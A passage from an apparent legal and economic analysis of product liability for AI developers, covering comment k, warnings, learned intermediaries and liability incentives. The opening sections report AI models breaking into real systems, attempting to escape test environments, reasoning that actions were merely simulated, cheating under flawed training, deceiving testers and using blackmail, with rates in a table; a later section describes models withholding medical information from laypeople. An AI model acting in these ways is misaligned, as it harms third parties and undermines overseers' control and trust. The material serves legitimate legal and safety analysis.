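The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had done so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was settling on its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added evidence. But the model still went ahead with the plan in roughly 45% of replays,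 about as often as before.

More direct messages worked better. When one line stated that the host was live on the public internet, no replay uploaded the package by the original route. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

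None of the original instructions had said which systems were off limits, so much of this looks like carelessness by the people who built and ran the tests. The fading effect of the reminders is harder to dismiss, because an agent that works for 20 hours will produce many turns after its last instruction. A court could reasonably find that careful testers would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins and still not know whether anyone could have built a less reckless model.

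The models were also running without the safeguards customers get. Anthropic's tests suggest its cyber classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents. Its "auto mode" check on coding agents would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A developer could therefore argue that the break-ins reveal little about the product it sells, which is the model together with its safeguards.

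### Contaminated training

A contaminated vaccine departs from its maker's recipe. The closest equivalent for a model may be a flawed training task, one that the model can pass by cheating or can't complete honestly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

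Mythos 5 was also trained on some flawed tasks. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, its reasoning excused bad behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved in the intended way. A plaintiff could call the flawed tasks contamination and argue that the model was not properly prepared. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and the milder biased reasoning it found did not increase during training. Anthropic could also cite Ramakrishnan's view that such tendencies are probably not manufacturing defects.

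A missing safeguard is a simpler case, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. If a developer's design includes a filter but some customers receive the model without it, that model is very like a product from a bad batch, and comment k would not excuse the defect.

### The same test on different models

Anthropic built two more simulations to see how its other models would behave. The first repeats the capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In the second, models get ordinary coding work that they can't finish without probing the limits of their test environment, and Anthropic counted their attempts to get out.

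| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone injured by Mythos 5 would point to Mythos 5.1 as the safer design, at least for sales after 5.1 was released. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and thinks the improvement in 5.1 may have come from training changes it had made anyway. If the fault shrank without anyone working on it specifically, it is hard to call it unavoidable.

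The percentages are unreliable because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in a simulation, and a model could recognise that it was in one. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement would help a plaintiff only if it came from training rather than from the models noticing the test.

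Comparisons between developers would be even more useful, because a rival's safer model could count as a feasible alternative. In February and March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI using the same process. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents that the companies use internally, and a product liability case needs the same assessment of models on sale.

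*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, gave several companies' models the same blackmail scenario, which was much like the one in Kutasov and colleagues' later tests. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated such behaviour in an older Claude model, so the closeness of these results does not show that nobody could have done better. Courts have long recognised that a whole industry can lag behind what is feasible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo, so the court found the tug at fault. The fact that four large developers all had models break out of tests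 is not a good defence either.

### Models that developers held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the model in late September, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

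If OpenAI had sold GPT-6.1 Astra anyway and the deception had injured someone, a plaintiff would say that waiting was the safer alternative, because the company's own tests had found the fault and a replacement was only weeks away. OpenAI could reply that Idaho's test counts only designs that existed at the time of sale, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was not ready in October. That is a fair point about design, but OpenAI would still have to explain why the public needed a model with known faults a few weeks early when the company could keep selling its older ones.

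If a developer fixes a fault before release, that counts as evidence that the fault was avoidable, but not that the model's other faults were. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove that OpenAI removed the deception. A court would want to compare both models' results on the same tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause matters more here because it is about a product. Anthropic presumably expects that someone can build better filters, or it would have little reason to wait. But the pause is also evidence that adequate filters did not exist in November 2026, and a developer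 would need to prove that kind of fact about the date of a sale.

These decisions cost money, which makes them more informative than promises. Amodei has listed delaying an earlier Mythos model and using unusually strict biological filters among Anthropic's commercially costly choices. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also acknowledged that a critic could suggest ulterior motives for each one.

Some employees at AI developers doubt that waiting will be enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), an Axios report, says that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. This is probably the best evidence in the record for calling a model unavoidably unsafe, since these employees know what methods exist and work for companies that profit from releases. However, some told Axios that the problem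 is fixable, while others said that training should stop.

A developer would be unwise to rely in court on its employees' warnings about a model. Comment k also requires that the product's benefits justify selling it, and a company whose own staff thought a model too dangerous to release would struggle to prove that they do. Prosser could easily justify selling the rabies vaccine. The employees' testimony would also help a plaintiff show negligence, because it would prove that the company had heard the warnings.

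### Whether outsiders can check the remaining risk

For a risk to be "known" under comment k, someone must be able to measure it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR, gave a best guess that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

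That endorsement is awkward for a developer to use. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs a new argument for the next, more capable model. The review is also about catastrophes, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a chatbot is reasonably safe for a suicidal teenager.

Jurkovic and her colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next two reviews, which covered the risk of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

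Readers can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's greater access lets it check Anthropic without giving anyone else a way to check METR's own conclusions.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle in a lawsuit. A judge can order a company to hand over documents under confidentiality, and under the Idaho and Arkansas rules the developer has to prove its case, so it can't benefit from evidence it withholds. But good measurements would still be lacking, so experts on each side could read the same confidential files and give the jury very different estimates. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly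 powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the benchmarks.

### How much experience a new model has behind it

Developers may answer that all this is normal for something new, and invoke comment k's passage on experimental drugs.

That passage still requires some real experience with the product, and the available figures don't give a usable rate of harm. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first three incidents spanned six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for Kevin Toner's vaccine was one severe reaction in every 100,000 to 310,000 doses. But the vaccine's rate comes from ordinary patients who took it as directed, while Anthropic's comes from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and its denominator includes runs that only might have reached the internet. Anthropic also says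 it doesn't know how often real use produces the conditions that provoked the harmful actions in its simulations.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in its first search and later found the fourth break-in while collecting files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Comparing companies by the number of break-ins they have disclosed would therefore penalise the most thorough one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution that its first three cases were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

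Developers also lose the allowance for inexperience as failures become public. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning before the incidents, but its pre-release tests did not reveal anything this severe. Anthropic might have persuaded an Idaho court that the severity could not have been discovered in early 2026. Since September, every developer has been able to read about both faults, a test for them, and some evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning.

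Henderson and Twerski read the experimental-drug passage as assuming that users knowingly accepted the risk. A business that signs up to try a new agent might do so, but neither the company that Opus 4.7 mistook for its target nor the users whose records the model downloaded had agreed to try it.

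## Warnings and expert intermediaries in case law and user studies

Comment k's last condition is that the product come with proper directions and warnings. Drug makers usually satisfy it by warning doctors, who decide what to tell their patients. AI developers only sometimes have a professional in the same position between the model and the person it might hurt.

### What makes a warning adequate

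Carole MacDonald was 26 when she got a prescription for Ortho-Novum birth control pills in 1973. The dispenser carried a warning that the most serious known side effect was abnormal blood clotting, which could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned that clots could damage the brain. Three years later a clot gave her a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. Neither text included the word "stroke", and she testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known about that risk.

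In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts restored a jury verdict for the plaintiff. It held that jurors can find a warning inadequate because of what it leaves out, how it is worded or the form in which the maker delivers it. A warning can also fail because it comes too late, sounds reluctant or is "lacking in a sense of urgency". Ortho argued that it had followed the FDA's labelling rules, but the court treated compliance as evidence of care, not conclusive proof. It added that jurors might think some outcomes worse than death, so a mention of fatal clots did not necessarily cover permanent disability.

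By that standard, a line under the text box saying that a chatbot can make mistakes is a weak warning. It names no particular harm and is the same whether the user asks about a recipe or an overdose. A more specific warning can still fail if the rest of the answer contradicts it. In May 2025 Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would ease the nausea he felt after taking kratom, a plant-based drug. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose. He died hours later, and his parents have sued OpenAI.

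Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturer generally can't rely on a warning, even a good one, if it could reasonably have designed the danger out of its product.

### How doctors became the people to warn

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from a case that the drug maker Sterling lost. Maxine Cornish took chloroquine, an arthritis drug that Sterling sold as Aralen, every day for about four years until December 1962, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. A British medical journal first described this side effect in October 1959, and from the second half of 1960 Sterling's salesmen gave doctors a revised product card that mentioned it. But the jury heard testimony that doctors did not regularly consult such cards, and Sterling did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963.

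In *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967, though later courts usually date it to 1966), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld an $80,000 judgment for Cornish. Sterling had argued that it had no duty to warn the few people who are unusually sensitive to a product. Some courts had accepted this argument for cosmetics, because a buyer who doesn't know she is allergic can't use the warning. The Eighth Circuit answered that a prescription drug has a learned intermediary, the doctor, between the maker and the buyer, and that a doctor who knows which symptoms to look for has an excellent chance of preventing the injury. So the doctor's presence was originally a reason for requiring a warning. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, but the court held that their negligence would not excuse a company that had failed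 to make reasonable efforts to warn them.

Other courts used the same idea to limit the maker's duty. A company that adequately warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the classic explanation in the Fifth Circuit's 1974 decision in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. He reasoned that prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, and that the doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient, can make "an individualized medical judgment".

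In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey quotes a law review article that gives a fuller list of reasons for letting manufacturers warn doctors instead of patients. Courts don't want to come between doctors and patients. Doctors are better placed to explain the risks, while manufacturers have had no good way to reach patients directly. The information is also hard to put into plain language. Section 6(d) of the Third Restatement keeps the rule, requiring the manufacturer to warn the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It adds an exception that requires the manufacturer to warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position.

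### When warning the doctor isn't enough

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. One of Wyeth's salesmen had helped to organise the vaccination campaign, whose posters urged people to "KO Polio". The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the doses. Within thirty days Davis had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Every bottle of 100 doses came with a leaflet about the risk, but the pharmacist didn't read it and the people taking the vaccine never saw the bottles.

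In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the Ninth Circuit agreed with Wyeth that comment k covered the vaccine. But it held that the company had to make sure the warning reached the people taking it, either by warning them itself or by requiring its customer to do so. Wyeth could have used posters, advertisements or a form for each person to sign.

Wyeth replied that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to matter. The Ninth Circuit refused to decide the question on statistics alone. Health officials had predicted that about 0.9 in a million people over 20 would catch polio naturally in 1962, so Davis had a real choice because his risk was about the same with or without the vaccine. This reasoning works against a chatbot developer that wants to rely on how rarely its model causes serious harm, because even a tiny risk of death or paralysis can require a warning when a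 sensible person might decide either way.

Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave her Wyeth's vaccine in 1970. About two weeks later she had polio. The nurse had read the leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass its warnings on to parents. Wyeth pointed out that it had taken no part in running the clinic, but the Fifth Circuit upheld a $200,000 verdict against it because a drug company should know how public clinics give out its vaccines. So a trained intermediary releases the maker from warning patients only if someone weighs the risks for the individual patient.

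In MacDonald's case, the jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her doctor, but the company lost because it had not adequately warned her. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reasoned that a healthy woman usually chooses the pill herself, while her doctor plays a fairly passive role, and that she may then see the doctor only once a year. The dissenting judge knew of only one other court that had departed from the ordinary rule for birth control pills.

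New Jersey made an exception for drugs advertised to patients. Norplant was a contraceptive made of six capsules that a doctor implanted under the skin of the upper arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth advertised it from 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can also have a duty to warn them. Such a company cannot easily argue that it has no way to reach patients, because it already spends heavily on doing so.

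The court softened this by presuming that a company has met its duty to patients if it followed the FDA's rules on advertising and labelling. It expected this presumption to settle nearly every case where the company had hidden nothing. Few other courts have adopted the advertising exception, and a federal appeals court had already applied the ordinary rule to Norplant under Texas law. Chatbot developers also advertise to the public, but no federal agency approves their warnings, so they would have nothing comparable to rely on.

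### Sophisticated buyers

A business that buys a dangerous material can also be an intermediary. William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979, and was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2011. Johns-Manville had made the pipe, which contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos. Special Electric, which had arranged sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville, argued that it didn't need to warn Johns-Manville about asbestos because Johns-Manville was the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the country.

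In the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the judges accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave the warning to its customer. But the supplier has to prove two things:

1. It adequately warned the customer, or it sold to a customer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on the customer to warn people further down the chain, and it was reasonable to do so.

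Whether a supplier reasonably relied on its customer to warn users depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. A customer may have a financial reason to withhold a warning that would make its own product harder to sell.

Special Electric lost on both points. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but nobody had proved that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s. The Supreme Court of California left in place the jury's verdict, which assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville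 and 18% to Special Electric.

Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the rule too lenient, since warning a direct customer about a danger is almost no burden. She also thought suppliers could probably now reach the eventual users, given advances in information technology.

### A doctor using a model

A hospital doctor who asks a model for possible diagnoses resembles the doctor Wisdom described. The doctor has examined the patient, can ignore the model's suggestion and owes the patient a duty of care. But the doctor may not know enough about the product. Sterling could have told doctors which changes in eyesight to watch for. A developer can warn that its model sometimes invents facts, but it usually can't say which answers contain invented facts.

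In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would create a federal defence based on this comparison. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which describe how it trained and tested the model and how it wants the model to behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures, and keep it up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the immunity. The bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

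The RISE Act would protect developers much more than the learned intermediary rule protects drug makers. That rule only determines whom the maker must warn, so a company that warned every doctor adequately can still face a claim over a contaminated batch or, in many states, a bad design. The bill would also go further than comment k, because it would cover ordinary negligence and would not require the developer to show that the fault was unavoidable. A developer could disclose a fault it knew how to fix cheaply, leave it in place and keep its immunity, unless a court found this reckless.

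The case for the bill depends partly on whether professionals catch a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without help and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the system had relied on did not significantly help.

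That system was not a language model, but Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with GPT-4o in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult the model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

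The trial was small, and doctors treating a real patient could have ordered another test. The planted errors were far more common than a good model's errors would be, though rare errors may be harder to catch because people stop looking for them. The two experiments don't undermine the learned intermediary rule, which doesn't depend on doctors being infallible, but they are a good argument against the RISE Act's broader immunity, which could leave the doctor as the only person to sue over a mistake that trained doctors often miss.

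### A company building on a developer's interface

Suppose a start-up builds a homework tutor on a developer's model, and over several weeks the tutor encourages a child's eating disorder. The start-up knows its users are children. It can restrict the model or choose another, and as the seller of the finished product it has its own duty to warn parents. The developer would argue that the start-up is a sophisticated buyer.

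Under the California rule, the developer would first have to show that the start-up had received a warning about this danger or should have known about it. Everybody in the business knows that chatbots make mistakes, but this is general knowledge, like Johns-Manville's knowledge of asbestos. The start-up may not know about a particular weakness the developer found in its own tests, such as safeguards that become less reliable in long conversations.

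The developer would then have to show that it reasonably relied on the start-up to warn parents. A company selling to worried parents has a reason to play down the risk. The developer is also better able to reach users than an asbestos supplier, which had no practical way to label somebody else's pipe. The developer's model writes the words the child reads, so the developer could train it to give a warning during the conversation, or could contractually require the start-up to include one. However, the developer may not know that the user is a child, and the start-up might instruct the model to leave the warning out.

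The developer could also use the component parts rule, which the Supreme Court of California discusses in the same opinion. Under this rule, the supplier of a sound component is not liable when another company builds something dangerous with it, unless the supplier helped integrate the component and the integration made the finished product defective. The rule would protect the developer if the start-up had caused the harm by telling the model to keep children talking for as long as possible. It would help much less if the model already tended to agree with whatever users said, because the component itself might then be defective.

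### A member of the public with a chatbot

A person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no intermediary, and no professional is responsible for their safety. The developer knows the most about the model's weaknesses. The user can reject the advice but may see no reason to. The closest precedent is the West Yellowstone clinic case, whose reasoning suggests that the developer should warn the user directly.

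Most developers give a warning in their terms of use. Jamie Lanphear, a defence lawyer at Reed Smith, considers a health chatbot with a notice that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". She expects plaintiffs to argue that the notice is inadequate if the product reads medical records, analyses symptoms and suggests whether to seek care, because its design encourages the use the notice warns against. The notice could also lose its force if the chatbot contradicts it when a user asks whether it is giving medical advice. Lanphear thinks causation may be the developer's strongest defence, since users often have existing illnesses, consult other sources or fail to see a doctor.

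Comment j to section 402A, the note just before comment k, lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. The Fifth Circuit applied the same assumption in the injured person's favour where the seller gave no warning. It presumed that Anita's parents would have acted on a warning unless Wyeth could prove otherwise.

Experiments suggest that the wording and placement of a warning matter a lot. In the 2024 study *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and let them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers were worded to express doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

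General disclaimers seem less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems with a language model's help. The measures reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but generally didn't make them better at telling when to trust the model. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of good and bad advice could hurt someone whose chatbot has correctly told them to go to hospital.

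Many models no longer give medical disclaimers. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Dropping a stock phrase that people ignore may do little harm, but a plaintiff could use the older models' disclaimers as proof that the developer was able to warn users and chose to stop.

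Users can also go wrong when the model could answer correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

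| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion from the model. Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers unpredictably. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

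GPT-4o and the other two models in the study are now well behind the best ones on sale, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But higher scores on medical exams would not show that they are, since the older models already named the right conditions when they worked alone. The study also weakens any developer's defense of its chatbot that relies on such scores, because the product's "intended and ordinary use" involves an ordinary person typing the questions.

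In *Defensive AI*, Gringras describes his own test of six frontier models. They left out critical information when a layperson asked about symptoms, but included it when the user wrote as a doctor. In his illustration, a woman with persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss gets a reply about eye strain. A doctor who describes the same symptoms is told that the patient may have a pituitary tumour and needs an urgent scan.

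Gringras argues that developers train models to be cautious to avoid lawsuits over bad advice, but this exposes them to lawsuits over what the models leave out. American law usually doesn't require anyone to help a stranger, but a person who starts to help must do it with reasonable care. He compares a health chatbot to a school crossing guard whom parents have come to rely on. In *Florence v. Goldberg*, a 1978 New York case, the city was liable when a guard failed to turn up and a car hit a child. He thinks a disclaimer protects the developer no more than a sign at the crossing denying responsibility would have protected the city.

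His argument about design is probably stronger. The developer already provides the safer alternative to anyone who claims to be a doctor, so it could hardly argue that nobody knew how to provide the missing information. The models in effect apply a crude version of the learned intermediary rule by reserving the details for doctors, but a layperson may not have a doctor, and nobody checks whether a user who claims to be one is licensed.

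Some caution is still reasonable, because a frightened person might misunderstand a list of possible cancers, and Bean and colleagues' results suggest that many people would make poor use of a complete answer. Gringras himself wants models to explain the context and how uncertain they are. Such an answer still gives the woman with the headaches a much better chance than a reply about eye strain.

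### People whom a warning can't protect

Most bystanders never see a warning, and it might not help them if they did. Hospital staff could read everything a developer publishes and still not learn which of their systems an intruder might attack using a model.

When a capability is dual-use, a better warning can make the danger worse. Under the Massachusetts test, a warning should describe the danger plainly and with the urgency it deserves. A notice that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into a certain kind of hospital software might satisfy that test, but criminals could also learn from it which model to use and what to attack. A vaguer notice would help them less, but it would give the hospital nothing to act on. The developer could instead report the flaws privately to the company that maintains the software. That protects the hospital only if the company repairs them before someone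 else finds them, and until then the hospital doesn't know about the risk.

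## Economic models of liability and safety investment

If warnings can't reach a hospital, it has to rely on what the developer did before releasing the model. One reason for a developer to spend money on safety is that it may have to pay for the damage, and economists have modelled how this incentive changes with the liability rule. Their models are simple, but they help show when comment k would reduce safety only slightly and when substantially.

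### Care level and activity level

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) distinguishes the activity level from the care level. It gives the example of a driver, who decides whether to make a trip and also how fast to go. An AI developer's activity level includes how many models it trains, how many people can use them and how long its agents run unattended. Its care level includes testing, filters and monitoring.

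In the simplest models, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care. A strictly liable company takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, a company that meets the court's standard of care is not liable and gains nothing from extra care, so if the court sets the right standard, the company will meet it but not exceed it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules assuming that people care only about average gains and losses and that the legal system costs nothing to run.

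Strict liability is better than negligence at encouraging precautions that courts can't judge. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. The firm may buy a newer and safer crane if it has to pay for every crane accident, but if it pays only for proven carelessness, it may keep the old one because a plaintiff would struggle to prove that it clearly needed replacing.

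Strict liability also affects activity levels, since a company that pays for all its accidents has a reason to do less of whatever causes them. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The longer drive exposes pedestrians to extra danger, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing it.

### A worked example

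Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $6 billion loss to other people, which is an expected loss of $60 million a year. Safeguard A, perhaps a set of classifiers, costs $20 million a year and cuts the expected loss to $10 million. Alignment research B costs $3 million and cuts it further to $5 million, but works only if A is also in place. A court can judge whether the developer should have installed A, but not whether it should have done B, because experts have no agreed way to measure what B achieves.

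The best outcome is to do both, at a total cost to society of 28 (23 for the safety work and 5 in expected losses). A alone costs society 30, and doing nothing costs 60. But the developer looks at its own costs, which depend on the liability rule:

| Rule | Neither | A | A and B | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | 60 | 30 | 28 | A and B |
| Negligence | 60 | 20 | 23 | A |
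| Comment k, with proof that no safer design exists | 60 | 20 | 23 | A |
| Shield in return for a warning or published report | 0 | 20 | 23 | Neither |

Strict liability gives the best result because B saves the developer 5 and costs it 3, and no court has to understand B. But this assumes that victims always recover their losses. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. If victims recovered only half of their losses, B would no longer be worth buying, because it would save the developer only 2.5 and still cost 3.

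Under negligence, a developer adopts only A, because a developer with A has met the court's standard and owes nothing. This result depends on the evidence available to the court. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that the best rule for medical AI varies with what can be learned from the record of a case, and that developers can design their systems with that record in mind. Keeping good evidence of B's effects would make it easier for a court to require B, so a developer has a reason not to keep it.

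The strict reading of comment k, as in Idaho and Arkansas, works the same way if the judge ignores B. The developer can prove that no safer design existed only with A, and is strictly liable without it. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and a judge might hold the uncertainty about B against it. The developer would then lose the protection, face strict liability for the remaining loss, and have a reason to pay for B.

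The shield in the last row removes the financial reason to buy either safeguard if it also blocks negligence claims, as the RISE Act would for professional use. If it leaves those claims available, as comment k does on most readings, the developer still buys A.

On these figures, society loses 2 a year if the developer skips B and 32 if it skips both, so the strict reading of comment k does little harm. It would do much more harm if most useful safety work resembled B. That is quite possible, because a court can check a test score far more easily than general behaviour, and Anthropic's experiments showed that a model's test score may not reflect how it behaves in general.

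### When the developer can't pay

Liability deters less when a person or company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

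Suppose the developer in the example has assets of 2,200. A catastrophe would still cost other people 6,000, but the developer's expected cost of doing nothing falls from 60 to 22. Under strict liability, buying A costs 20 and leaves a one-in-600 chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of about 23.7. Adding B raises the total to about 24.8, so the developer buys neither.

Under both negligence and the strict reading of comment k, the developer buys A, because A costs 20 and ends its liability completely. A rule that looks lenient can therefore lead to more safety spending than strict liability, as long as the developer has to invest in safety to escape liability.

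Negligence does better than strict liability only when the developer's assets are between a third and two-fifths of the possible loss. With assets below 2,000, the developer would rather risk everything than pay for A under either rule. Above 2,400, it pays for A under strict liability too, and above 3,600 it also pays for B. Most of the current lawsuits are over individual deaths, which the large developers can presumably pay for, but insufficient assets are a much more serious problem for catastrophes.

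Ramakrishnan bases one of his main arguments for negligence on insolvency. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme.

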